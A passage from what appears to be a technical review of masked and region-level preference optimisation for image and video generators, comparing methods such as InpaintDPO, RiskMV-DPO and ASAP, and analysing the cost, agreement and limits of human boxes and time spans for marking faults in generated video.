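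InpaintDPO therefore masks the subject out of the preference loss and trains the model to reproduce the subject with the ordinary inpainting loss, which uses no rejected image. The printed formula multiplies by the mask but doesn't divide by its area. Dividing would matter less here than for a small region such as a hand, because it would increase the loss on a background that fills 70% of the frame by a factor of only 1.4.

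In the ablation, GPT-4o gave the spatial relations 1, 3 or 5 points. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The last column shows how far the subject grew beyond its true outline:

| Training | Scale | Position | Viewpoint | FID | Subject growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 99.05 | 8.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.52 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 115.37 | 8.4% |
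| Masked DPO and inpainting loss | 3.92 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 98.87 | 5.6% |
| Full method | 3.94 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 96.43 | 5.1% |

Ordinary DPO makes the model clearly worse than no training at all. The mask prevents this, but masked DPO improves the spatial scores by at most 0.05 over the untrained model. This comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the mask and the inpainting loss, which were added together. When Li, Tang and colleagues replaced the inpainting loss with another way of preserving the subject, the spatial scores hardly changed but subject growth rose to 7.8%. The inpainting loss therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in outlines, and the mask for the recovery in spatial scores.

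Most of the later gain in position, from 3.96 to 4.05, comes from a loss that brings the rewards of two good images of the same subject closer together, without using a rejected image. In a separate study with over 10,000 votes, the full method's Elo rating was 100 points above the original generator's, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

### Pairs that differ only inside the mask

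*Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskMV-DPO, a method for generating what several cameras on a car would record in a dangerous situation. Most of each frame is road, buildings and sky, while the danger comes from a few moving vehicles. To make a preference pair, a program takes two copies of a real clip and adds noise only within a mask that covers the moving areas. The copy with weaker noise is labelled chosen and the one with stronger noise rejected, so no person or model has to judge them.

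The mask is the product of two maps. One measures how much each latent cell changes from frame to frame. The other projects points along the vehicles' paths into each camera's view and draws a soft spot around each one. The ablation includes a run with random masks as a control for location. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and foreground FID covers only cropped objects:

| Training | FID | FVD | Foreground FID | Agreement between cameras |
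|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.91 | 94.84 | 35.0 | 0.812 |
| DPO with random masks | 20.91 | 93.01 | 33.6 | 0.818 |
| DPO with motion masks | 19.42 | 91.67 | 32.1 | 0.825 |
| DPO with motion and projected paths | 19.33 | 89.51 | 31.0 | 0.841 |

Random masks account for about a third of the improvement in foreground FID and FVD, and for none of the improvement in FID. The rest appears only when the mask covers the moving vehicles, so the mask's location seems to matter. However, Lin and colleagues don't state whether the random masks had the same area as the vehicle masks. The method also includes an ordinary fine-tuning loss that covers only the masked region, so part of the benefit may come from extra training on vehicles rather than from the preference pairs.

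Lin and colleagues also report that a detector finds vehicles more accurately in their generated video than in an earlier generator's, with a score of 30.50 compared with 18.17. The ablation doesn't include this score, but its largest drop in FID, from 19.33 to 16.79, came from adding features that describe the scene's geometry.

RiskMV-DPO deliberately uses pairs with unequal noise levels, which is a reason for caution because unequal noise levels kept Wu and colleagues' generated videos from improving. Read literally, its formulas also use the same real clip as the target on both sides of a pair, so the preference loss can improve predictions from weak noise while worsening those from strong noise. The fine-tuning loss counteracts this, which may be why the results still improve.

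### Who draws the mask

The masks in these losses have quite different origins:

| Method | What the mask covers | Source of the mask | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shi and colleagues' method | A damaged body part | The procedure that made the damage | Fixed in advance, then checked by people |
| PhysInsert | The planned place of the inserted object | Boxes from a vision-language model | A model's ranking |
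| InpaintDPO | Everything except the subject | BiRefNet, a segmentation model | 50 annotators |
| RiskMV-DPO | Moving vehicles | Motion and projected paths | Less noise wins |

None of the studies with masked losses had annotators reject an image and mark the faulty region. RichHF-18K has marks of that kind, but Liang and colleagues used them for prediction and repair. The masked-loss results are therefore evidence about masks made by programs, and whether human clicks would work as well remains to be tested.

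Only the masks of Li, Shi and colleagues mark errors in the strict sense. Their method, ASAP, starts with a generated picture of a person that annotators have judged anatomically sound, and pairs it with a faulty version. For some pairs, a model is told to redraw one body part with an error. For others, a program alters the pose skeleton, a stick figure of the body's joints, and generates the picture again. Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 pairs and kept just over 10,000. The two pictures in a pair differ mainly inside the mask, where they score 0.53 on SSIM, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images, compared with 0.98 outside it.

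The masks in InpaintDPO, PhysInsert and RiskMV-DPO only show where a fault could be. In PhysInsert, the box shows where the plan puts the mug. If the generator draws the mug well but draws its shadow in the wrong direction, the shadow may lie outside the box, in which case the regional loss trains the model on a part of the picture with no fault.

### Seams at the edge

A hard mask gives one cell full weight and its neighbour none, so the loss has no term for how well the two sides fit together. Li, Tang and colleagues found this weakness in their masked loss and added a second loss for the boundary. They crop the two images of a pair differently, so that the subject is in a different place in each, and apply DPO to the whole of each crop. The pushes toward one image and away from the other then no longer fall on the same cells, although the model still moves away from the same subject in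 another position. A score for how well the parts of an image fit together rose from 0.250 to 0.258, and FID fell from 98.87 to 97.42. Both improvements are small, and neither metric measures seams directly.

Masks with gradual edges, like the soft spots in RiskMV-DPO, should also help. For repairs, Liang and colleagues widen the mask, which gives the generator room to redraw the transition.

Seams can also get into the training data. In ASAP's redrawn pairs, only the rejected picture has been inpainted, so a model could learn to avoid the faint traces inpainting leaves, such as a change of texture at the edge of the hand, without learning anything about fingers. The pairs made from altered skeletons are safer in this respect because the same generator makes both pictures.

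### Changes outside the region

A mask limits where errors count, but the model uses the same parameters for the whole picture. An update that improves hands can therefore change faces or backgrounds, and a loss computed only inside the mask doesn't measure those changes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their regional updates may affect the background even with the whole-frame term. Their ablation shows no decline in smoothness or aesthetics, but it doesn't measure how well the original background is preserved.

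InpaintDPO's inpainting loss protects the subject by keeping it close to a known correct version. The whole-frame term in PhysInsert and the weight of 1 outside the mask in ASAP only keep the rest of the picture in the comparison, where the two images may hardly differ.

ASAP also sets a fixed target for the gap between the chosen and the rejected image. DPO always rewards a larger gap, and Li, Shi and colleagues found signs that very large gaps harm overall image quality even while anatomy improves. They replace DPO's logistic loss with $(\delta - \tau)^2$, where $\delta$ is the mask-weighted gap and $\tau$ is the target. If the target is 1 and the gap has reached 1.5, the loss is 0.25 and the next update makes the gap smaller.

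### Faults between two regions

Some faults don't belong to any one region. If a bottle is as tall as the chair beside it, either the bottle is too large or the chair is too small. InpaintDPO can mask the chair because the user supplied the bottle, which must stay as it is. When a model generates the whole picture, neither object is fixed, so either could be masked, and the choice determines whether the model is trained to shrink bottles or enlarge chairs. The instructions for RichHF-18K avoid the problem by having annotators mark only the word in the prompt when two things are in the wrong position.

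A masked loss can still teach relations, because the model's prediction inside the mask depends on the whole noisy picture. The model can learn to draw a smaller bottle when there is a chair next to it. But the masked error can't teach it a correction that belongs outside the mask, such as the ripples around a mug that now floats.

One solution is to include both sides of a mismatch in the mask. In RiskMV-DPO, two cameras may show the same truck, and the fault can be a mismatch between the views even if each looks fine alone. Adding the projected paths places the mask on the truck in both views. This raised the agreement between cameras from 0.825 to 0.841, more than twice the gain from replacing random masks with motion masks, but hardly changed FID.

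## What the marks cost and how far annotators agree on them

Programs supplied the masks in most of the masked losses, and one likely reason is the price of human marks. The annotation time for one usable record is roughly

$$T = \frac{A}{q}\,\big(t_{\text{view}} + t_{\text{judge}} + n\,t_{\text{box}} + t_{\text{bounds}}\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{view}}$ is the time to watch the clip, $t_{\text{judge}}$ the time to reach a verdict, $n$ the number of boxes, $t_{\text{box}}$ the time per box, and $t_{\text{bounds}}$ the time to set the start and end of the event. $A$ is the number of annotators who each do the whole job, and $q$ is the share of records that pass quality control. Dividing by $q$ spreads the work on discarded records over the records that remain.

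The VistaDPO-7k record about the baby and the red toy makes a useful example because it has many boxes. Huang and colleagues report neither working times nor a discard rate, so several of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the clip | 50 s | Assumed: one viewing of a clip whose last box is at 46.61 s |
| Judging the answers | 15 s | Assumed |
| Boxes | 15 | Nine for the toy and six for the baby |
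| Time per box | 7.4 s | Measured on still images |
| Setting the start and end | 20 s | Assumed |
| Annotators | 2 | Reported |
| Share kept | 0.8 | Assumed |

The bracket comes to 50 + 15 + 111 + 20 = 196 seconds, and $T$ to 490 seconds, or just over eight minutes. Without the boxes and boundaries, $T$ would be 162.5 seconds, so the marks triple the annotation time. Wu and colleagues also needed about three times as long per pair for DenseDPO's segment labels, but the match is a coincidence of the values assumed here.

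At 490 seconds per video, marking all 3,878 videos would take about 530 hours. That would cost about $5,300 at the $10 an hour that *GeneVA* paid its annotators, though the PhD students who marked VistaDPO-7k may have cost more. The toy record may also not be typical, since the bottle record has only three boxes.

The share of records kept has a large effect on $T$. If quality control removed half the records, each remaining one would take 784 seconds. The 20 seconds for boundaries is the least reliable input, because a sip has a fairly clear start, while a fault that fades in may take several replays to mark. With 60 seconds for boundaries and 80% of records kept, $T$ would be 590 seconds.

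### Seconds per box

The figure of 7.4 seconds comes from *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), whose annotators drew 90% of the boxes by extreme clicking, which means clicking on the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points of an object to determine its box. In the older method, annotators click on the corners of an imaginary box, which often lie outside the object, so a tight fit takes several adjustments. Drawing with the older method took 25.5 seconds per box, verifying the box's quality took another 9.0, and checking the image for further objects took 7.8. At 25.5 seconds per box, the toy record would take about 19.5 minutes.

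In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2017) report cutting annotation time by a factor of five, from 34.5 seconds to 7. The 34.5 seconds appear to include both drawing and verification in the older method. Drawing alone became about 3.5 times faster.

With extreme clicking, drawing a box twice is faster than drawing it once and having someone verify it, at 14.8 seconds against 16.4, if verification still takes nine seconds. With the older drawing times, drawing and verifying was faster, at 34.5 seconds against 51. Su, Deng and Li had found in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* that having a second person verify a box was cheaper than having several people draw it and combining the results. A second drawing also provides a measure of agreement, which a verifier's yes or no does not.

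All these times are for objects in still images. In a video, annotators also have to find the right frame, although they can often start from the box in the previous keyframe. Faults probably take longer to mark than objects because extreme clicking depends on definite points, such as the top of a cup, and a patch of flickering texture may not have any.

### How a small difference becomes a large one

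Before annotators could work on Open Images, they had to draw 800 practice boxes with an IoU above 0.84 against reference boxes, in no more than 20 seconds each. For the first box in the bottle record, which is about 100 pixels across, a shift of about four pixels both sideways and down would lower the IoU to 0.84. For a 20-by-20-pixel box around a malformed finger, a shift of less than one pixel in each direction would be enough. The threshold applies to matches with a reference, so it doesn't show how well annotators agreed with one another.

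Annotators who pass a test at the start may still work unevenly afterwards. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared several common quality checks for box drawing. The only one that improved quality was giving workers occasional items with known answers and showing them how accurate they had been. With refinements, this raised box accuracy by 7%. Such items are easy to prepare for an object like a red toy, but for faults in generated video, someone must first decide which answer is right or plant a fault in a known place.

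Time spans have the same sensitivity to size. If two annotators mark spans of length $L$ that are offset by $d$ seconds, their IoU is $(L-d)/(L+d)$, as long as the spans still overlap. The table gives this case and two others for a difference of one second:

| Second annotator's span | 3-second event | 30-second event |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 1 s later, same end | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Starts and ends 1 s later | 0.50 | 0.94 |
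| Starts 1 s earlier and ends 1 s later | 0.60 | 0.94 |

A filter that requires an IoU of 0.7 would discard the short event in all three cases and keep the long one. If short events are common, this raises the cost per record and removes many brief actions from the training data. A limit in seconds would treat both events alike, but it would allow too much error for some uses. For example, losing one second of a three-second segment in VistaDPO's clip term could remove the sip.

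### Four ways to save labour

Four recent datasets mark faults in generated video. *GeneVA* limits each annotator's workload. In *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a tracking model extends the annotators' masks through the clip. *Skyra* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combine times, boxes and descriptions from human annotators with model-written supervision.

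| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Quality control | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneVA | 16,356 clips | Crowd workers, one per clip | Tutorial and a full viewing before marking | Not measurable |
| BrokenVideos | 3,254 clips | Number not given | People inspect and correct the masks | None given |
| ViF-CoT-4K, for Skyra | About 4,000 samples | 25 trained professionals | Several rounds of review | None given |
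| Verus-Bench | 192 clips, half of them real | Number not given | Manual review of every mark | None given |

GeneVA's annotators could mark at most five faults per clip. In a pilot, people had disagreed about what counted as a fault, and the limit was meant to make annotators report the most noticeable ones first. They marked about one fault per clip on average. By contrast, four-fifths of the clips that Chinchure and colleagues studied had at least three errors. Those clips were longer and came from other generators, but GeneVA's annotators may well have stopped after the most obvious fault. An unmarked area in GeneVA may therefore still contain a fault, so it shouldn't count as a good example in a training loss.

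GeneVA also saves drawing time by interpolation. An annotator draws a box in the first and last frame of a fault, and the tool fills in the frames between them. The interpolated boxes can miss an object that changes direction. Suppose an annotator had drawn only the first and last boxes in the bottle record, at 12.34 and 15.78 seconds, and the tool had moved the box between them in a straight line. At 14.56 seconds, the interpolated box would span heights from about 262 to 364 pixels, but the actual bottle is between 152 and 241 pixels because the lady has raised it. The two boxes don't overlap, at what may be the moment she drinks. An annotator can avoid this by adding a keyframe wherever the direction changes, but each keyframe requires drawing another box.

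For BrokenVideos, annotators click on a faulty region, and SAM2, a model that outlines objects and follows them through video, produces the masks. The annotators then check and correct the masks frame by frame. This yields about 336,000 region annotations, or roughly 103 per clip. Since 80% of the clips have only one or two faulty regions, most of these annotations must mark the same region in successive frames, so they are useful for training but are not all independent judgements.

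If annotators drew three boxes on the toy record, a tracker supplied the other 12, and each of those took two seconds to check, the total time would fall by a third, from 490 to 328 seconds. The main risk is that a tracker follows the object and not the fault. If a hand is deformed for half a second and then looks normal, SAM2 will probably keep following the hand, so a person still has to decide in which frame the fault ends.

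Skyra's annotators compared each generated clip with the real video it was modelled on. For each fault they recorded a type, an explanation, a time span and a box, and they also marked the corresponding place in the real video. Marking both videos helps separate generation faults from ordinary compression or motion blur, but it roughly doubles the marking. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then expanded the short notes into step-by-step explanations. This saves people a lot of writing, but the longer text can include details that no annotator noted. The precise times are also less useful in training because Skyra receives only 16 frames of a five-second clip, so a fault shorter than about a third of a second can fall between two frames.

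Zhang and colleagues turn each human mark into a neutral question, such as whether an object keeps its shape, and use the mark as the answer. To keep the questions from giving away the answers, they add questions about things that look normal. A model proposes these, and a separate step verifies them. For about two-thirds of the 36,309 training questions, the answer is that the thing looks normal. If both the annotators and the verification step missed a fault, the detector would learn to call it normal.

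### Do annotators see the same faults?

The four datasets don't directly show how far annotators agree. GeneVA has no repeated annotations because the budget went to more videos. Li and colleagues say their reviews aimed for consistency between annotators, but they give no agreement score. They also report that annotators struggled to find precise faults in the best clips and that labels for poor clips were often very noisy.

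The human score of 0.508 in Chinchure and colleagues' tests gives some idea of the difficulty, but it doesn't isolate disagreement about boundaries.

The marks in Verus-Bench also tend to be shorter and smaller than those in RewardData, an earlier dataset of human-marked faults. About two-thirds of the faults in Verus-Bench last no more than 17.5% of the clip, while about two-thirds of those in RewardData last more than half of it. About a third of the boxes in Verus-Bench cover more than roughly 16% of the frame, compared with about two-thirds of those in RewardData.

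Different videos could explain some of this. The instructions probably matter too, since Verus-Bench's annotators searched frame by frame for brief, local faults and drew a box in each frame. RewardData has one fixed box per fault, which has to be larger if the fault moves. Combining the two datasets in a masked loss would mix marks with quite different meanings.

Annotators also find it hardest to agree on brief faults. In Verus-Bench, 133 of 321 faults last at most a tenth of the clip, or half a second in a typical five-second clip. The models receive four frames per second. If two annotators' half-second spans are offset by one of these frames, their IoU is 0.33.

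A training loss could make use of disagreement by taking averaged marks like RichHF-18K's as weights, so that a place only one person marked would count for less. Some noise may also be harmless, since DenseDPO lost little visual quality when 20% of its labels were wrong. However, those labels only recorded which copy was better in a given second, and a misplaced box may do more damage.

The simplest remedy would be to have two people independently mark a random sample of perhaps 200 clips. At the working times assumed for the toy record, the second set of marks would take about 11 hours. It would be best to report separately how often both people found the same fault, how far apart their boundaries were in seconds, and how much their boxes overlapped. A single average IoU would not show whether they saw different faults or drew the same one differently.

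### From detection data to preference pairs

So far, researchers have mainly used these datasets to train and test models that detect generated video and explain their verdicts. GeneVA used its marks to train a fault detector and a model that describes each fault. BrokenVideos trained models that outline faulty regions. Skyra and Verus-Insight were trained first on written explanations and then with reinforcement learning.

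It is uncertain whether stating a location makes a detector better at finding faults. In one development test, Zhang and colleagues compared versions of their model with and without times and boxes in the output. Including them raised the F1 score for finding faults from 16.1 to 18.3 after training on object tracking, but lowered it from 17.2 to 16.7 after training on localization.

None of the four papers turns its marks into preference pairs. The closest work is *VideoVeritas* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which uses DPO, but to train a detector. Qwen3-VL-32B answers questions about possible faults in a video, with timestamps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses these answers to write an analysis. For videos that need close inspection, this analysis is the chosen response. The rejected response comes from the model in training, whose prompt contains the wrong label, so it tends to invent reasons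 for that label. For videos that contradict known facts, the preference is reversed, and the model's own reasoning is the chosen response.

A second loss term keeps the response fixed and changes the video, as in the visual contrast pairs of Wang and colleagues. As in TPO, the timestamps affect only the text of the responses. Tan and colleagues use locations more directly in the next stage, where reinforcement learning rewards overlap between predicted and correct times and boxes. Those examples show ordinary objects and events, for which marked data already exists.

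GeneVA could provide pairs for training a generator, because it has three clips for each of its 5,452 prompts and a quality rating for every clip. But the three clips come from different generators, and Sora's have clearly higher average ratings, so many pairs would teach a model to imitate Sora's general look. The marks also can't replace the ratings. The correlation between a clip's rating and how much space and time its boxes cover is −0.26, so coverage accounts for about 7% of the variation in ratings. A small box around a melting face may matter more to a viewer than a large one around a blurred wall.

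Skyra's data may be more suitable because each generated clip has a real counterpart with a corresponding mark. The real clip could be the chosen output and the generated clip could be the rejected one, with the loss restricted to the two marked regions. The regions could still differ in size, position and content, so the comparison would be less controlled than one between DenseDPO's matched copies.

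### How well models find faults in 2026

Detectors trained on GeneVA and BrokenVideos give very different impressions of how hard the task is. GeneVA's detector, trained on just 800 clips, had an average precision of 13% when a box needed an IoU of only 0.25 to count as correct, compared with about 1% for random boxes. When the required IoU was 0.75, its average precision fell to 0.4%.

On BrokenVideos, training raised GLUS's mask overlap on faulty clips from 0.13 to 0.67. However, the training prompts indicated whether a clip had a fault. If the test prompts did too, the 0.67 score measures only how well GLUS locates a fault when the prompt indicates that there is one. GLUS's overlap score was lower on clean clips, at 0.48.

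Zhang and colleagues tested whether models find faults without such help. The first column shows the share of human-marked faults that a model reported, the second the share of its reports that matched a human mark, and the third its accuracy in telling real from generated clips, averaged over the two classes. All the figures are percentages for Verus-Bench:

| Model | Faults found | Reports matched | Real or generated |
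|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 13.9 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29.9 | 25.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.4 | 18.5 | 89.1 |
| Skyra | 5.3 | 11.6 | 69.3 |
| VideoVeritas | 7.5 | 4.1 | 79.2 |
| Verus-Insight | 15.0 | 17.1 | 89.1 |

Even the best of these models missed about two-thirds of the marked faults. The results probably overstate how well the models locate faults, because a report counted as a match if it described the same fault, whatever time or box it gave. They may also be too harsh, because reporting a real fault that the annotators had missed counted as an error. Without an agreement score, we can't tell how often this happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the matches, so its mistakes affect every row. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and Gemini 3.6 Flash from July, and newer models may do better.

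A correct verdict on a clip is weak evidence that the marks behind it are correct. In one clip, a plank rises off the ground on its own between 7.25 and 7.75 seconds. Verus-Insight correctly classified the clip as generated, but it had examined a chicken and a barn and missed the plank. If a program used its report as an error mark, the loss would train the generator on the wrong part of the picture. In another clip, a potter's fingers merge with the clay. VideoVeritas examined the hands but described the contact as natural.

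A common way to save labour is to have a model propose marks and people accept or reject them. GPT-5.5's results on Verus-Bench imply that it reported about 560 faults, of which 104 matched a human mark. Checking them all would take about 84 minutes at nine seconds each, the time it takes to verify a box in a still image. This would remove the false marks, but 217 of the 321 faults would still be missing, and someone would have to watch the clips to find them.

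Events in ordinary footage are more clearly defined than faults, but models don't locate them reliably either. Zeng and colleagues' model reached an F1 score of 42.3 in 2025, though newer models may do better. For events, people also need to check whether the marked segment is enough to answer the question, because a model can find the two seconds in which the lady holds the bottle to her mouth but leave out the moment just before, when she opens it.

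## What a time span or a box cannot express

Some faults have no particular location, so more careful marking would not help. For example, a caption may describe a cyclist correctly but leave out the bus behind her. The caption then contains no wrong words to mark as an error. An annotator can draw a box around the bus in the photograph, but this is an evidence mark and doesn't show which part of the caption to change. Correcting the caption works better because the original and corrected versions differ in the words about the bus.

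### Boxes around things that are missing

A similar problem arises when a generated image lacks an object that the prompt mentions. Liang and colleagues told their annotators to mark only the word in the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, asked for boxes instead. Their 112 annotators marked faults in 30,096 generated images as either artifacts, such as fused fingers, or misalignments with the prompt, such as missing objects and wrong counts, spatial relations or styles.

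The guidelines call for a box that fits tightly around the fault, which is easy with fused fingers. If a hat is missing, the annotator presumably has to draw the box around the bare head. If the prompt is for two cats and the image has three, any of them could be the extra one, so a box around the left one may penalise a perfectly drawn cat. If the prompt is for a watercolour and the image looks like a photograph, the box has to cover the whole image, which makes the masked loss the same as the ordinary one.

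On average, a misalignment box is 9.9 times as large as an artifact box. Zhang and colleagues lower the reward at each place a box covers, by a tenth as much for misalignments as for artifacts. An average box of either type therefore has about the same total effect, but the penalty for a misalignment, such as a missing hat, is spread over a much larger area than the penalty for an artifact, such as a bad finger.

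### Distant moments and pacing

In a generated clip, a woman may put on a blue coat at second 2 and take off a green one at second 9. Each moment looks fine on its own. A record can store a box for each coat, but it also needs a link between the boxes to show that the two coats should be the same. Even with that link, the record doesn't show which colour is wrong, and changing either one to match the other would fix the error.

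Pacing is even harder to express. Suppose a cook spends eight seconds of a ten-second clip reaching for a knife and chops the onion in the last two. An annotator who thinks the reach takes too long could mark the first eight seconds, but a loss restricted to them would train the generator away from the reaching hand, which looks fine.

### Sound that does not match the picture

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of mismatched sound and picture in which a fall is visible at about 5.0 seconds but its impact is audible at about 3.1. Both times are correct, and the picture and the sound may each be flawless, but the gap of about 1.9 seconds between them is a fault.

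Wen and colleagues made such clips from Oops, a collection of videos of accidents. Gemini proposed the time of each visible event and of its sound. GPT and Claude checked the visible event against ordered frames, and people checked the sound. A program then shifted the audio earlier or later in some clips and replaced it with silence or another video's soundtrack in others.

The shifted clips allow an unusual kind of preference pair. For the original clip, the chosen answer is that sound and picture are synchronized, and the rejected answer describes the shift. For the shifted clip, the same two answers swap roles. Write $h$ for the DPO reward of the first answer minus that of the second. If a model ignores the audio, $h$ is the same for both clips because the pictures are identical, and the two losses add up to

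$$-\log \sigma(h) - \log \sigma(-h) \ge 2\log 2 \approx 1.386$$

The total loss is lowest at $h = 0$, where training starts. Making one answer more plausible regardless of the soundtrack raises the total, for example to 1.448 at $h = 0.5$. The model can therefore lower the loss only by distinguishing the two soundtracks. The bottle record doesn't require the model to use the video, since it can learn to prefer the sip answer without it.

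The model can still find a shortcut in the audio. If the program leaves silence where it has moved the soundtrack, the model can detect the shift from the length of the silence without comparing sound and picture.

The researchers trained Qwen3-Omni-30B, first by fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table gives percentages of correct answers. Sync is their own synchronization test, VGGSync uses clips from another source, and Video-MME tests general video understanding. All the DPO runs start from the fine-tuned model in the second row and include general video data:

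| Training | Sync | VGGSync | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 36.8 | 69.2 |
| Fine-tuning on synchronization data | 73.9 | Not given | Not given |
| DPO, rejected answers with a changed event or time | 83.0 | 56.6 | 69.2 |
| DPO, answers that swap roles, same general data | 82.2 | 55.7 | 69.2 |
| Final recipe: answers that swap roles, other general data | 83.1 | 56.4 | 70.1 |

The untrained model classified 98% of the shifted clips as synchronized, so its score of 34.3% is about what it would get by always giving that answer if a third of the clips were in sync. Training clearly changed this without harming general video understanding, but fine-tuning provides about four-fifths of the gain on Sync. The pairs whose answers swap roles have a sound theoretical advantage, but in these results they do no better than the other pairs with the same general data.

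Training on timing also did little to help the model detect silent or replaced soundtracks. After Wen and colleagues added a small amount of training on these two edits, average accuracy over the three kinds of edit was 28 points above the original model's. The tests for silent and replaced soundtracks may make models look worse than they are. The question for silent clips is "Describe the audio you hear in this video", which implies that the clip has audio. For replaced soundtracks, the grading instructions count an ambiguous answer as a failure to detect the mismatch, so a model that accurately describes both the picture and the wrong sound may get no credit.

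### Where a fault shows and where it comes from

Wen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 about a clip with delayed audio but gave it only the frames. The model answered that the impact sound lined up with the visible fall. It had no audio and apparently inferred the sound from the picture and the question, so no time span in the clip could mark the cause of the error.

A box on an image can show where a fault appears, but not what in the model produced it. Suppose a model describes a person in an empty living room because living rooms often contain people. A box around the sofa shows where the claim is false, but the cause is a pattern in the model's language. In a generated image, a sixth finger is visible in the hand, but an early denoising step that set the outline may have caused it. A mark on the finger still shows what training should improve.

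### Does the model use the region?

A model can give the right box and still base its answer on something else. *MagiC* (2025), a test of reasoning about images, scores whether a model mentions the relevant boxes, but the paper cautions that this measures neither the model's internal attention nor the faithfulness of its reasoning steps. Finding out whether the answer depends on a region requires changing the region and seeing whether the answer changes.

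Experiments of this kind give mixed results. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) covered the regions that its model attended to most on V\*, a test of small details in images, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Covering the same number of random regions lowered accuracy only to 77.7%, so the model clearly needs the regions it attends to.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which crop parts of the image while they reason. Replacing the crop with a wrong region or random noise, or covering the evidence inside it, had relatively little effect on either model. This may be because the original image remains available, so the model can answer from it without relying on the crop. The paper's own training method made the crop matter more.

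*Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) tested its model with correct boxes, random boxes and the model's own boxes. Random boxes hurt accuracy, so a box's location matters. The trained model reached 93.2% with its own boxes and 93.7% with the correct ones, so human boxes would add almost nothing when the model answers. It also lost less accuracy than the untrained model when the boxes were random. This is useful if boxes are unreliable, but it could also mean that the model had learned to rely on them less.

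Marks can also be filtered by whether the marked region affects the answer. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) alters a region and keeps it as a label only if two judge models both become clearly less confident in their answer. This produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 examples. The filter would remove boxes around objects that look relevant but don't affect the answer. It could also remove correct boxes, because a judge that relies on learned patterns instead of the evidence will stay confident when the evidence is gone.

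All these experiments concern regions that a model attends to, crops or receives as input. The closest test of a model trained on marked preference pairs is the masking experiment with VistaDPO, in which greater sensitivity to covered objects brought only a small gain in accuracy.

### Fine and coarse feedback at equal cost

Annotators could use the time they spend on detailed feedback to give a larger number of simple verdicts instead. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the two options for reward models that score generated images. Their detailed feedback consisted of up to 12 scores per image, eight for qualities such as distortion or brightness and four for how well the image matched different parts of the prompt. None of the scores was tied to a location in the image.

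The fine-grained reward model predicted detailed scores for each image and combined them linearly into an overall rating, while the coarse model predicted the overall rating directly. Both learned from human ratings of about 5,000 images, and the coarse model predicted ratings of new images better. It was also cheaper, because if every score costs the same, the money for overall ratings of 1,200 images would buy detailed scores for only 100.

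The difference was much less visible when people compared the images each model preferred. They chose the coarse model's image in 25.6% of cases and the fine-grained model's in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

Collins and colleagues suggest several reasons why the detail didn't help. Other models had supplied the 12 scores, which may not match the scores people would give. The linear formula may be too simple. The scores may also have covered the wrong qualities, so a second experiment used an artificial verdict that depended only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. Scores for those three qualities gave a better reward model than the verdict alone. Adding the other scores helped little, and using only the other scores made the model much worse.

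This is also the best defence of detailed feedback, which can do better than coarse feedback if it covers what people care about. The assumption that each judgement takes equally long was probably too harsh on detailed feedback as well. In the human comparisons, an overall judgement took 52.7 seconds, while judging all eight image qualities took 186.4 seconds, about 3.5 times as long rather than eight. But the time saved would not explain why the coarse model was better with the same number of images.

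With boxes, annotators can mark some flaws that a list of named qualities leaves out, such as a deformed hand. For complaints about style or pacing, however, a named quality is more informative than a box around everything.

Annotators can also give finer feedback by marking how strongly they prefer one response to another. In later work on text models, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that reward models learned better from several levels of preference than from a simple choice between two responses, including on unfamiliar data. The experiments sampled the labels from a simulated judge, so they don't show how difficult or expensive it would be to collect such labels from people.

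Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without boxes on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. With one overall reward per image, the generator drifted towards an illustrated look, and the average probability a detector assigned to its images being real fell from 0.211 to 0.149. Subtracting penalties inside predicted boxes raised that probability to 0.228, and four other quality measures also improved slightly. The researchers tried three penalty settings and kept the only one that improved all five measures, so the result may overstate the benefit.

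This comparison also involves unequal amounts of work. The boxes took about 1,085 hours, or some 130 seconds per image, on top of the work that went into the overall reward model. DenseDPO's comparison is still the closest to equal work, and there a majority vote over the same labels lost most of the advantage of marking times.

Models may be able to learn detailed rewards without detailed annotation. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns a reward for each sentence from verdicts on whole responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) acknowledges that detailed rewards can improve training but argues that hand labelling can't keep up with the amount of data modern models need. Both papers are about text. If their approach also works for video, human marks would be worth collecting only if they beat rewards inferred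 from verdicts on whole responses, and published comparisons haven't tested whether they do.

### Safety preferences

An answer can be accurate and still harmful. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a stranger's house key and asks for the depth of each notch. A correct answer could help them copy the key. A box around the key shows where to look, but not whether the annotator wanted an accurate answer or a refusal. VistaDPO's object term would make the answer depend more on the key, which doesn't help if the model shouldn't give that answer. Similarly, if someone asks about a new haircut, an annotator can mark a cruel remark in the reply, but a box around the hair adds no information.

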